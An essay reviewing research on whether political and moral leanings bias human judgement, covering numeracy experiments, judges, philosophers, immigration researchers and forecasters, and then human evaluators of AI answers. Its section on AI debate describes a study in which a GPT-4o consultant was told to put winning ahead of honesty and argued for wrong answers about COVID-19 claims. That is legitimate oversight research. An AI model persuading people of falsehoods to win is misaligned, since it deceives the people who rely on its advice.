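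Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be right when the correct answer suited their politics. Numeracy did not change this gap. The same increase in numeracy raised accuracy by 11.1 points when the correct answer suited their politics and by 11.0 points when it didn't.

On gun control, the pattern was close to the opposite of Kahan's. People below the median in numeracy did 19 points better when the correct answer suited their politics, while those above it did only 2 points better. The difference was not quite significant (p = 0.09). On taxes, the results were in the same direction as Kahan's, but also not significant (p = 0.07). With about 470 people per topic, both results could be due to chance.

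This is the strongest single test, but it has some weaknesses. Some of the paper's confidence intervals do not fit their estimates, so it is hard to say how large an effect the study could have missed. Participants also took the numeracy test before they saw the table. When Chung and colleagues varied the order, they found a partisan gap only among people who took the test afterwards. Answering arithmetic questions first may make people more careful. But Stagnaro and colleagues still found a clear partisan gap, so the order can't have removed it entirely.

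Before their own study, Stagnaro and colleagues counted one independent success, six failures and three mixed results among earlier tests of Kahan's finding. The count makes the evidence against Kahan look stronger than it is, because the failures include the study of 55 people, the one with the helpful shortcut and the one about masks. Even so, the best-designed test found no sign that numeracy increases or reduces partisanship. A numerate evaluator is likely to be more accurate on political questions, but may favour their own side as much as anyone else does.

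None of these experiments supports the same conclusion about schooling. A degree may also bring things that matter more than numeracy, such as politically engaged friends. To test education directly, researchers would need to report how the partisan gap varies with schooling among people of similar numeracy, and recruit enough people who left school early.

### Prior beliefs without a motive

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand raised a different objection in *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning* (2021). Liberal Americans belong to a group that favours gun control, but they probably also believe already that it works. So an experiment comparing liberals with conservatives compares people who differ in both group loyalty and prior belief. Good reasoners might rely more on their prior beliefs without wishing to protect their group.

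Relying on prior beliefs can be reasonable. Suppose two readers see a study that denies some claim. Before reading it, one thought the claim was 90% likely to be true and the other thought it was 10% likely. Both think there is a 50% chance that the source is reliable. A reliable source would be right 90% of the time, and an unreliable one would be right half the time.

Let p be the probability that a reader gave the claim beforehand. A reliable source would deny the claim with probability

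d = 0.1p + 0.9(1 − p)

The first term covers the cases where the claim is true and the source makes a mistake, and the second covers those where the claim is false and the source is right. An unreliable source would deny the claim half the time. Because reliable and unreliable sources seemed equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the source is reliable, after the denial, as

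d / (d + 0.5)

| | Reader who believed the claim | Reader who doubted the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claim is true, before the study | 90% | 10% |
| A reliable source would deny it (d) | 18% | 82% |
| Source is reliable, after the study | 26% | 62% |
| Claim is true, after the study | 79% | 5% |

Both readers became less confident in the claim after reading the study, as they should have, and neither had wanted it to be true or false. But the reader who believed the claim now thinks the source is probably unreliable, and the reader who doubted it thinks the source is probably sound, so to an observer each seems to trust only evidence that suits them.

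Scientists reason this way too. When an experiment in 2011 seemed to show neutrinos travelling faster than light, most physicists correctly suspected a fault in the equipment.

The calculation shows only that researchers can't infer a motive from people's distrust of unwelcome evidence. It doesn't show that partisans are reasonable, because it takes the 90% and the 10% as given, and a person may have reached such a confident belief through years of motivated reasoning.

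It also doesn't apply directly to the handgun tables. Participants had to say what the numbers showed, not whether gun control works or whether they trusted the study, so their prior beliefs should have been irrelevant. Baker and colleagues cite research suggesting that people find this distinction difficult. Some participants may have answered a question about the world instead of the one about the table. Baker and colleagues add that this would be hard to call rational if participants were trying to follow the instructions.

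Prior beliefs could also affect how carefully people check an answer. A surprising result is more likely to be a mistake, so it makes sense to look at it again. Suppose everyone's quick answer to the table is wrong, and people check it 80% of the time when it surprises them and 30% of the time when they expected it. Suppose also that checking leads 75% of numerate people and 25% of less numerate people to the correct answer.

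| | Correct when the quick answer was surprising | Correct when the quick answer was expected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| More numerate | 60% | 22.5% | 37.5 points |
| Less numerate | 20% | 7.5% | 12.5 points |

In this invented example, everyone has the same habit of checking, but the gap is three times as large among numerate people because their checks succeed three times as often. Kahan and colleagues found a similar result in 2013. Group loyalty could produce the same figures if people checked unwelcome answers more often than welcome ones, so we can't tell from accuracy alone why people checked.

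One of Kahan and colleagues' own results suggests that expectations matter. People with average politics and numeracy were 26 percentage points more likely to be right when the table showed that the handgun ban was associated with more crime. Kahan and colleagues had not predicted this. Their explanation is that many people of all political outlooks expected the ban to fail, so they were less willing to accept a shortcut that made it look successful.

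*Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024), a philosophical critique, reconstructs the steps in Kahan's explanation and concludes that they involve motivation to reason, but no motivated reasoning. In that explanation, numerate partisans who dislike the quick answer go on to compare the two fractions correctly. Their wishes affect how long they keep working but don't distort the calculation. If the critique is right, even a successful replication would only weakly support identity-protective cognition.

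An evaluator who checks an AI system's claims only when they are unwelcome will approve too many mistakes that fit their views, whether the reason is loyalty, surprise or laziness. The reason may matter little to someone who has to use the answer. It matters more to someone who wants to fix the problem, because an instruction to check every claim equally would help an evaluator who checks claims out of surprise more than one who is determined to reach a particular conclusion.

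Stagnaro and colleagues tried to separate political loyalty from prior belief by asking participants for their views before showing them the table. People were 8.1 points more likely to be right when the correct answer suited their political identity, down from 9.3 points before adjusting for these views. An answer that matched their prior belief added a further 6.1 points. Neither effect varied with numeracy.

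Prior beliefs therefore seem to account for only a small part of the partisan gap, but a short survey question measures belief crudely. Two people who both say they support gun control may differ greatly in how sure they are that it reduces crime, and stronger partisans are probably surer. The adjustment would miss this difference, so the 8.1 points would include some of the effect of belief.

Baker and colleagues propose a more direct test. Researchers would train people to judge only the data in front of them, make sure they understood the instruction, and then see whether they still did better when the correct answer suited their side. If the gap disappeared, the cause would probably be a skill people hadn't learned. If well-trained people still misread tables whose correct answer went against their side, a motive would be the more likely explanation.

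## Do professionals keep their political and moral leanings out of their judgements?

Baker and colleagues proposed training people to judge only the evidence in front of them. Judges and lawyers have had years of similar training in ignoring facts that are irrelevant to a legal question. Yet about three-quarters of Americans tell pollsters that politics influences judges' decisions.

Real court rulings are poor evidence of whether judges keep their political and moral leanings out of their decisions. Parties tend to settle disputes that have an obvious answer, so the cases that reach a ruling are unusually likely to divide judges. Some laws also call for a moral judgement, so a liberal and a conservative judge can disagree over them without either breaking the rules.

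### Two statutes, four groups of readers

Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) avoided these problems in *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* by inventing two cases. They asked 253 American state judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public to rule on the cases as a judge would.

In the first case, a law banned leaving junk or debris in a wildlife reserve, and the defendants had left 400 reusable water containers in the desert near the Mexican border. Half the participants read that the defendants were aid workers who had left the water for people crossing the border illegally. The other half read that the defendants were construction workers who were building a border fence and meant to drink the water themselves.

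In the second case, a police officer had warned a family-planning centre that a job applicant was secretly on the other side of the abortion debate. The law punished officials who "knowingly" broke a ban on disclosing such information. The officer said he hadn't known about the ban, and participants had to decide whether that was a defence. Depending on the version of the case, the centre either gave out information on abortion services or counselled women on alternatives to abortion.

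The meaning of either law doesn't depend on who the aid workers are or which centre it is. Afterwards, participants answered four questions about their values, which placed them on two scales, one from hierarchical to egalitarian and the other from individualist to communitarian.

Members of the public ruled in line with their values. Among hierarchical individualists, 77% ruled against the aid workers but only 41% against the construction workers. Among egalitarian communitarians, 52% ruled against the aid workers and 74% against the construction workers. These differences of 36 and 22 points average 29, which matches the estimate from Kahan and colleagues' statistical model. The table shows the model's estimates, for all four groups, of how many percentage points more likely people were to find a violation when that verdict suited their values, with a 95% margin of error.

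| | Water containers | Police officer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 29 ± 9 | 16 ± 9 | 22 ± 6 |
| Law students | 8 ± 20 | 15 ± 18 | 12 ± 14 |
| Lawyers | −1 ± 22 | 5 ± 19 | 2 ± 14 |
| Judges | −6 ± 20 | −5 ± 14 | −5 ± 12 |

Judges and lawyers showed no sign of favouring their own side. They also agreed with one another much more than members of the public did. Most of them ruled that the containers were not debris and that the officer had broken the law, while the public split almost evenly in three of the four versions.

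The evidence for a lack of bias is stronger for judges than for lawyers. Kahan and colleagues calculated that the judges' results were 20 times as likely if judges had no bias as if they had a bias of 10 points. The lawyers' results were only about twice as likely. Even the judges' results were only about three times as likely with no bias as with a bias of five points. The students' results are compatible with both no bias and as much bias as the public had, but the best estimate is about half the public's bias.

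Participants also rated the dangers of several things, including global warming, nuclear power and the legalisation of marijuana. On these questions judges and lawyers divided along the same cultural lines as everyone else, and Kahan and colleagues found no sign that legal experience had protected them from the influence of their cultural outlook.

### Trained recognition

These results don't fit well with the simplest version of Kahan's theory, in which good reasoners are the most divided. In earlier research, judges averaged 1.23 correct answers on the three-question cognitive reflection test, compared with about 0.65 for the public. If reasoning skill were all that mattered, judges should have been more divided than the public over the water containers.

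Kahan and colleagues' explanation is that professional judgement depends partly on fast, trained recognition, an idea they take from Howard Margolis's work on how experts assess risk. A strong chess player sees that a position resembles others that have led to an advantage. A doctor needs a plausible first guess about a patient's illness to know what evidence to collect. The legal scholar Karl Llewellyn called a similar ability in lawyers "situation sense".

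In the police officer's case, a lawyer would recognise a familiar type of problem, in which a defendant claims not to have known the law. The lawyer would then focus on the word "knowingly" and how much of the sentence it covers, rather than on abortion, so deliberate reasoning would start from the facts that matter. Someone without legal training doesn't have this category, so abortion may well be what they notice most. The explanation also accounts for the judges' division over nuclear power, since they weren't trained to know which facts about a reactor to look at.

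Kahan and colleagues did not measure what participants noticed, so the experiment supports this mechanism only indirectly. It also compared different people instead of following the same people through their training, so those who become judges may have been unusually impartial to begin with. The difference between students and lawyers is well within the margin of error.

### From invented cases to real courts

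The participants received a short description with every fact settled. Real judges often have to decide what happened and which witness to believe, so their sympathies have more chances to affect the result. The participants also knew they were in a study of legal reasoning, and their rulings had no consequences. All the judges were volunteers from state courts, mostly recruited through judicial conferences, so the results may not apply to the Supreme Court.

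The choice of cases may matter even more. In the police officer's case, between 82% and 95% of lawyers found a violation, whatever their values and whichever centre they read about. When lawyers agree this strongly, their politics can have little visible effect on their answers. An experiment with two such cases can't show what judges do when legal training leaves the answer open.

Redding and Reppucci (1999) asked judges and law students about research on whether the death penalty deters crime. The judges' politics did not predict whether they would admit the research as evidence, but did predict whether they would treat it as decisive in ruling on whether the death penalty was constitutional. Kahan and colleagues argue that this difference is not evidence of bias, because the constitutional question legitimately calls on a judge's values. That may be right as a matter of law, but it also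 means that a judge's expertise doesn't remove politics from the verdict when the question requires a value judgement.

Sympathy may also sway judges regardless of their party. Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie (2015) found that judges were more willing to accept a medical-marijuana defence from a married accountant with three children than from an unemployed 19-year-old on probation for beating his ex-girlfriend. Liberal and conservative judges reacted similarly. Kahan and colleagues reply that the accountant had bone cancer and the younger man only occasional mild seizures, a legally relevant difference. The judges could therefore have been applying the law correctly.

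### Philosophers and moral dilemmas

Moral philosophers' judgements might be unusually stable, because they spend their careers working out which features of a case matter. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested this by giving professional philosophers and two comparison groups the same hypothetical cases in different orders.

Some of the cases concerned the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than causing the same harm as a side effect. The usual illustration is a runaway trolley about to kill five people. In one version, a bystander can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. In another, the bystander can stop it only by pushing someone into its path. Other cases concerned the difference between acting and failing to act, and moral luck, the question of whether people deserve more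 blame when the same careless act happens to turn out badly.

The order in which people read the cases should not affect their judgements. If 70% of people approve of diverting the trolley when they read that case first, but only 50% approve when they read it second, then at least a fifth of people would have answered differently in the other order. This is a sign of unreliability even if nobody knows the right answer. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found order effects of similar size in all three groups. The order also influenced which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, so some may have been fitting their principles to the verdicts they had just given.

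A second experiment in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) also tested the effect of wording. It used a version of a problem by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman in which a disease threatens to kill 600 people. In the standard form, some participants choose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving everyone. Others choose between 400 certain deaths and a two-thirds chance that everyone dies. Both groups face the same options, but people are more willing to gamble when the wording mentions deaths.

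The philosophers were as susceptible to wording and order as academics from other fields. Making participants wait and encouraging them to consider other descriptions of the case did not reduce either effect. According to *Professional Philosophers' Susceptibility to Order Effects and Framing Effects*, an earlier draft of the paper, the effects were no smaller among philosophers who reported expertise on the issues in question.

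Defenders of philosophical expertise can object that the two groups were doing different tasks. Philosophers know the trolley problem well and may recall arguments about it, while other people react to something new. This weakens the comparison, although familiarity should make a philosopher's answer more stable.

They can also say that a philosopher's skill lies in building and criticising arguments over months, not in giving quick verdicts. The failure of the enforced delay is only weak evidence against this, because a pause during a survey is not much like writing a book. Stable judgements, like agreed ones, can still be wrong, so the experiments don't show whether philosophers' considered views are better than other people's. But an evaluator who has a few minutes to score a chatbot's answer to a moral dilemma will give a judgement closer to the quick verdicts that Schwitzgebel and Cushman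 measured.

Neither experiment tested whether philosophers favour conclusions that suit them. *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility* (2011) comes somewhat closer. It reports that irrelevant features such as personality still biased the intuitions of people with verified expertise in the free will debate.

### Researchers who study immigration

Scientists who review papers do much the same job as experts who grade an AI system's reports. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, describe two experiments on reviewers. In the first, psychologists reviewed a paper on students who had occupied a campus building. Some read a version in which the activists had higher well-being than other students, and the rest read an otherwise identical version with the opposite result. Left-leaning reviewers rated the paper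 significantly higher when it favoured the activists. In the second, Norwegian researchers rated the same study design more highly when its conclusion supported left-liberal views.

These reviewers were working within their profession, but the conclusion still affected their opinion of the method. Prior beliefs alone could have this effect, so it isn't necessarily motivated reasoning.

Borjas and Breznau reanalysed an earlier experiment that Breznau had helped to run. In it, 158 researchers in 71 teams used the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Before starting, the researchers said whether they thought immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The teams produced 1,253 estimates of the effect, ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive.

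On average, teams that favoured immigration reported slightly positive effects (0.014) and teams that opposed it reported slightly negative effects (−0.019). Of the anti-immigration teams' estimates, 11.9% were negative and statistically significant, compared with 2.8% of the pro-immigration teams' estimates. When Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the researchers' disciplines, skills and experience, the gap between the two averages grew from 0.033 to 0.085. The adjusted gap is equivalent to moving from the 16th percentile of the adjusted estimates to the 63rd.

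About two-thirds of the adjusted gap came from five analytical choices, such as which countries to include and whether to measure the number of immigrants in a country or the number arriving each year. The organisers of the original experiment had concluded that researchers' characteristics did not explain the results, but they had compared teams while holding such choices constant. Borjas and Breznau argue that this hides the effect of ideology, because ideology influences the results through those choices.

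They don't claim that anyone cheated. A team may have stopped looking once it found a result that made sense to it, much as Kahan thinks numerate partisans stop when a quick answer suits them. Other participants, who saw descriptions of the methods but not the results, also rated moderate teams' methods higher than those of either pro- or anti-immigration teams.

The result may not be reliable. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, attribute it to how Borjas and Breznau coded the teams' disciplines. Borjas and Breznau's model gave each combination of disciplines its own average. If only one team has a particular combination, that average fits the team perfectly whatever it found, so the team doesn't affect the estimate of ideology's effect. Auspurg and Brüderl say this effectively removed four teams, with 80 estimates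 that contradicted the hypothesis. When they recoded the disciplines to include these teams, the effect of ideology was no longer significant.

According to *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a blog post about the dispute, Auspurg and Brüderl estimated 84 models and found a significant effect only in Borjas and Breznau's preferred model and two close variants. A reader commented under the post that some libertarians favour immigration partly because they hope it will weaken support for welfare, so it isn't obvious which result a pro-immigration researcher would want.

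Borjas and Breznau (2026) reply in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* that their critics have presented no new evidence. They add that Auspurg and Brüderl have rechecked more than ten studies and declared every one fragile, which may indicate a bias of their own. Even if it does, that doesn't answer the point about the four teams.

Borjas and Breznau had also tried 883 versions of their analysis in the original paper, and 88% showed an effect at the looser 10% significance level. Each side has therefore found support for its view in nearly all the models it considers reasonable. The study is weak evidence that ideology biased the estimates, because only nine teams opposed immigration and the unadjusted difference in averages was small.

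It is much clearer that experts can disagree widely about the same data. The Max Planck Institute's *Felix Rusche contributed as an analyst to a large-scale international replication study* describes a project in which independent analysts repeated the analyses of 100 published studies. All the analysts of a study reached its original conclusion in only about a third of cases, and experienced researchers were as likely as others to diverge.

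### Political experts' forecasts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 forecasts of political events from 284 experts and compared them with what happened. Many questions had three possible outcomes. According to *Expert Political judgment*, a set of notes on his book, the experts typically had a doctorate and 12 years' experience but barely did better than someone who gave each outcome a one-in-three chance.

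This doesn't mean that they knew almost nothing, because overconfidence can cancel out real knowledge. A common way to score a forecast is to take the difference between each probability and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not), square the differences and add them up. Lower scores are better. Equal odds on three outcomes always score

(2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)² = 0.67

An expert who gives one of three outcomes 80% and the others 10% each scores 0.06 when right and 1.46 when wrong. This expert has to be right about 57% of the time to score as well on average as someone who gives all three equal odds, while a person picking at random would be right 33% of the time.

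*Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of the book, reports that the experts forecast much better than Berkeley undergraduates. But neither years of experience nor forecasting within their own field made them more accurate, and subject knowledge increased their confidence more than their accuracy. Tetlock said in a Knowledge at Wharton interview, *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, that political experts are very good at asking insightful questions and imagining possible futures, but not at forecasting.

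Among the forecasters Tetlock studied, conservatives and liberals were about equally accurate. The better forecasters differed from the worse ones in how they thought. Tetlock called the better ones foxes, who know many small things and draw on several explanations, and the worse ones hedgehogs, who know one big thing and apply it everywhere. A hedgehog's big idea can be political. The Long Now Foundation's (2007) summary of a talk by Tetlock quotes him as saying that partisans of all kinds are prone to "occasional bouts of ideologically induced insanity."

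In later forecasting tournaments, Tetlock and his collaborators randomly assigned some volunteers to a short course on reasoning with probabilities, and those who took it made modestly more accurate forecasts. The improvement was in overall accuracy, so it doesn't show that the training made anyone less partisan. Most of the volunteers were also not political experts.

### Rules, feedback and the trained task

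The results for judges and philosophers are compatible, because the two groups faced different kinds of distraction. Judges can see that the defendants are aid workers, and legal training gives them a reason to ignore that fact. A philosopher who reads one trolley case before another has no such fact to ignore, because the influence comes from the order of the cases. Kahan and colleagues note that judges, too, have only limited resistance to influences of this second kind, such as hindsight. Professional training may protect people from irrelevant facts they can recognise, but do much less about influences they don't notice.

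Shared rules help keep professionals' leanings out of their judgements only if they leave few choices open. Lawyers largely agree on which facts bear on a statute. The immigration researchers also shared a set of accepted methods, but they combined just five of their choices in 58 ways, each of which someone thought defensible. Experts who grade an AI system's answer about the effects of immigration would be similarly free to decide which evidence counts.

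Working within their own field does not seem to be enough to make professionals' judgements reliable. The judges appeared neutral only on legal questions, but the philosophers and scientific reviewers were affected by irrelevant features of questions in their own fields, and the political experts forecast no better inside their specialisms than outside them. On this evidence, a company has some reason to trust a lawyer of any political outlook to grade a chatbot's reading of a statute, but no special reason to trust the same lawyer's grades on the dangers of nuclear power.

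None of these studies varied feedback, so its role is harder to judge. Trained recognition is supposed to improve as people learn from their successes and failures. Political experts seldom get clear feedback, since events take years to unfold and a forecaster can always claim that time will prove them right. Judges get feedback when a higher court overturns them, but it only shows what other judges think. In law, unlike in most other subjects, that is close to learning the right answer, because agreement within the profession helps settle what a statute means.

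Kahan and colleagues nonetheless think their results are a reason to discount, though not dismiss, claims that politics distorts climate scientists' work, because those scientists also have trained habits of recognition in their own field. They say the best test would be an experiment on the scientists themselves.

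## What happens when people with strong views judge AI answers to contested questions?

Experiments on evaluators are also the best way to find out whether strong views distort their judgements of AI. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) report an experiment about COVID-19 that compared debate between two AI systems with consultancy, in which judges hear from a single AI adviser.

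### Debating claims about COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 Americans and chose 68 of them as judges. Half held mainstream views, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. The judges evaluated 121 claims that experts had already checked against scientific papers. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical masks, and another was that men often have more antibodies than women after exposure to the virus.

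In each session, a judge first decided whether a claim was true and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The judge then read three rounds of arguments by GPT-4o, with the option to ask questions in response, and decided again. GPT-4o could cite both reliable sources and misinformation, but the judge could not check either. The consultant's instructions put winning ahead of honesty. The table shows how often judges were right in the 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions.

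| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy with a single adviser, and sceptics were 4.7 points more accurate. The paper's summary presents these gaps as improvements from debate, but debate itself raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. The gaps differ because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate.

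Debate's advantage over consultancy was statistically significant for mainstream judges but not for sceptics (p = 0.2). A figure caption gives p < 0.01 for the sceptics, but a gap of 4.7 points between two sets of about 220 sessions can't be that significant. Rahman and colleagues also tested whether the advantage depended on judges' beliefs and found no significant difference (p = 0.13). The study therefore doesn't show that debate helps one group more than the other.

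The evidence that debate helped judges overall is stronger. We converted the published percentages to counts and found that judges changed their answer in 117 debates, 74 times to the right answer and 43 to the wrong one. A split that uneven would be unlikely to arise by chance if the sessions were independent, but they may not be, because each judge took part in about nine. In consultancy, judges changed their answer 164 times, 79 to the right answer and 85 to the wrong one.

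The ten-point gap between the two methods is harder to interpret because Rahman and colleagues did not assign judges at random. All 68 judges did the consultancy sessions first. The researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These judges were only slightly more accurate before the debates than the full group had been before consultancy, so they probably didn't know much more about COVID-19. But they had more practice, and people who read arguments carefully may gain more from a debate.

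### Strong views about the pandemic, weaker views about the claims

When the single adviser contradicted a judge's first answer, the judge switched sides about 60% of the time, although Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement often triggers resistance. People who had made up their minds about a claim would probably not have switched so often. Judges seem to have had strong views about the pandemic but much weaker ones about many of the specific claims.

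The similar starting accuracy of the two groups fits this explanation, since a person who thinks masks are useless has no obvious reason to be wrong about men's antibodies. But the groups could also have started with similar accuracy because the claims included some that matched each group's views. Rahman and colleagues report only each group's overall accuracy, so checking this would require comparing how accurately each group judged claims that matched its views and claims that didn't, as Kahan and colleagues did with the handgun tables.

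The choice of claims may also have reduced the difference between the groups. GPT-4o and then the researchers selected claims where people's beliefs might affect their judgment and where both the true and the false answer would sound plausible to a non-expert. The plausibility requirement makes sense for testing debate, but it may have removed the claims on which sceptics and mainstream judges disagree most.

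The published breakdown also shows why the single adviser made the mainstream judges less accurate. This table gives their accuracy after consultancy, split by whether the adviser argued for the right or the wrong answer.

| Judges | Adviser argued for the right answer | Adviser argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 86% | 29% |
| Sceptical | 82% | 47% |

Before hearing the adviser, both groups had been right about 60% of the time in either case. Mainstream judges then followed wrong advice in 71% of sessions and sceptics in 53%, so the mainstream judges' problem was being too easily persuaded. People who trust scientific authorities may also trust an adviser that cites papers, but the study didn't test this. The difference between the groups is also uncertain, because the overall gap in accuracy after consultancy was not significant (p = 0.11) in a model that allowed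 for repeated judgements by the same person.

Consultancy, in which judges heard from a single adviser, also made their confidence a worse guide to whether they were right. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, a type of squared-error score for forecasts in which lower is better. Judges' scores improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate but worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy. They would have scored 0.25 by always saying 50%, which is better than their score after consultancy.

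Rahman and colleagues then tried to imitate the judges with AI. They gave GPT-4o each person's age, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19, and had it judge the same claims. With debate, these simulated judges were right up to 78.5% of the time, compared with 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona. But they agreed with the people they were imitating in only 66.1% of debates. If one judge is right 78.5% of the time and another 70.1%, and their errors are independent, they will agree about

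0.785 × 0.701 + 0.215 × 0.299 ≈ 61%

of the time. GPT-4o without a persona agreed with the human judges slightly more often, at 67.9%. The simulated judges may be accurate, but they are a poor way to find out how people with particular views would judge a debate.

### When partisans choose what to check

Partisanship had a much larger effect on Birdwatch, the Twitter pilot that became Community Notes. Volunteers flagged misleading tweets, wrote notes to correct them, and rated one another's notes. MIT Sloan's *New research highlights how Twitter is working to reduce spread of misinformation* (2022) summarises a study of these volunteers by Allen, Martel and Rand.

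| Volunteers | Rated Democrats' notes helpful | Rated Republicans' notes helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 83.1% | 43.3% |
| Republicans | 25.9% | 87.1% |

The two gaps average about 50 points. One party's notes may have been better, but that can't explain both gaps, because it would widen one and narrow the other. Volunteers were also more likely to fact-check tweets from the other party. Democrats were three times as likely to fact-check a Republican's tweet as a Democrat's, and Republicans were 1.5 times as likely to fact-check a Democrat's tweet as a Republican's.

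Even so, many of the flags seem to have been justified. Professional fact-checkers examined 57 of the flagged tweets, and 86% were rated misleading by at least one fact-checker. This standard is lenient, since fact-checkers often disagree and only one had to rate a tweet misleading. The figure also doesn't account for misleading tweets that volunteers left unflagged because they liked the message.

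In *Harnessing Partisan Motives to Combat Misinformation*, a working paper that had not been peer reviewed, Martel, Allen and colleagues (2024) showed 2,380 Americans a feed of true, false and non-political headlines and asked them to flag the false ones and explain why. They also analysed data from Community Notes. More politically motivated people flagged in a more partisan way, but were at least as good as others at separating true from false.

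An invented example shows how both can happen. Suppose people see equal numbers of four kinds of headline and flag these shares of each kind.

| Headline | Less politically motivated | More politically motivated |
|---|---|---|
| False, favours the other side | 30% | 60% |
| False, favours their own side | 20% | 20% |
| True, favours the other side | 10% | 15% |
| True, favours their own side | 10% | 5% |

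The less motivated group flags 25% of false headlines and 10% of true ones. The more motivated group flags 40% of false headlines and the same 10% of true ones, so it does better overall. But it is also much more one-sided, flagging 37.5% of headlines that favour the other side and 12.5% of those that favour its own, compared with 20% and 15% for the less motivated group. If all the flaggers came from the more motivated half of one party, they would miss 80% of the false headlines that favoured that party.

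Martel and colleagues' result doesn't prove that partisan feeling makes people more careful. Their measures of political motivation included a short quiz on politics and public policy, and people who scored well may have recognised more false headlines because they knew more about politics. Paid raters of AI outputs also usually have to judge whatever the organiser gives them, so motivation can affect how carefully they check the answers but not which ones they see.

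### Raters' politics and toxicity labels

Companies also use human labels to train programs that detect abusive language. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) tested how raters' politics affect such labels. In its first study, 641 Americans rated how offensive and how racist they found 15 social media posts. Five posts were prejudiced against Black people, five used African American English (a group of dialects common among Black Americans), and five contained swearing that wasn't aimed at any group.

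| Posts | Rating | Correlation with being conservative |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Black | Racist | −0.44 |
| Anti-Black | Offensive | −0.37 |
| Swearing | Offensive | +0.17 |
| African American English | Racist | +0.08 (not quite significant) |

Political leaning accounts for about 19% of the variation between raters in how racist they found the anti-Black posts, but only 3% of the variation in how offensive they found the swearing (these shares are the squared correlations). A scale of racist beliefs predicted racism ratings of the anti-Black posts better than political leaning did. Raters who scored higher on that scale tended to find the posts less racist, with a correlation of −0.57.

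Conservative raters were more lenient than liberal raters about anti-Black posts but stricter about swearing. Adjusting for each rater's general strictness wouldn't remove this difference, because which group is stricter depends on the post.

The second study was closer to ordinary labelling work. Sap and colleagues had 173 people rate 571 posts, with six raters per post. Conservatives rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist. People who scored higher on the scale of racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts lower ratings, but political leaning had no significant effect on those ratings.

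Sap and colleagues also compared these ratings with scores from PerspectiveAPI, a widely used toxicity detector. For anti-Black posts, its scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs and at 0.17 with the ratings of people who scored low. Both correlations are weak, and the difference between them was not quite significant (p = 0.056). If the difference is real, the views of the people who labelled the detector's training data may have caused it, but the comparison can't establish that.

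These studies used posts written by people, but raters of chatbot answers face similar questions about what counts as offensive. Sap and colleagues deliberately asked for personal impressions. A company can instead define what counts as offensive and ask raters to apply the definition. If the definition covers posts that reject a doctor because of race, a rater who marks such a post as inoffensive has made a mistake, even if they disagree with the definition.

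### Who sees slant in a chatbot's answer?

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked Americans to judge the political slant of AI answers directly. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people made 180,126 evaluations of answers by 24 language models on 30 political topics. Participants compared the answers with each other without knowing which model had produced them.

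Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of 30 questions. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven, but Republicans thought the slant was stronger. The perceived slant was smallest for Google's models and four times as large for OpenAI's.

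Partisan hostility alone can't explain this result, because Democrats had no partisan reason to find the answers too left-wing. People can agree about the direction of a slant but disagree about its size without anyone being wrong. Suppose an answer sits at −2 on a scale from left (negative) to right (positive). If a typical Democrat regards −1 as neutral and a typical Republican regards +1 as neutral, the Democrat sees a slant of one point to the left and the Republican sees three. The average is two points if the raters are split evenly between the parties, but 1.4 if four-fifths are Democrats. A measure of perceived slant therefore depends on both the answer and who rates it.

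Hall describes a later round of the research, from late summer 2025, in *AI's Political Architecture*. Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated unslanted answers much higher in quality than slanted ones. Members of each party also rated answers that leaned their way higher than members of the other party did. If these ratings were used in preference training, raters from one party would reward a model somewhat for leaning their way, but apparently more for staying neutral.

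That conclusion depends on how people decide that an answer is neutral. If the same people rate both slant and quality, they may call an answer unslanted because they agree with it. Their apparent preference for neutrality would then partly be a preference for agreement. Researchers could check this by having one group rate the slant and another rate the quality.

### Scoring facts and scoring values

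Hall argues that contested political questions have no correct answer to measure bias against. Many of the questions in the study do depend on values. One was whether the United States should abolish the death penalty, and an Alibaba model generated the argument that abolition "promotes fairness and shows that human life is always valuable". Raters may disagree about this argument even if they agree on every relevant fact.

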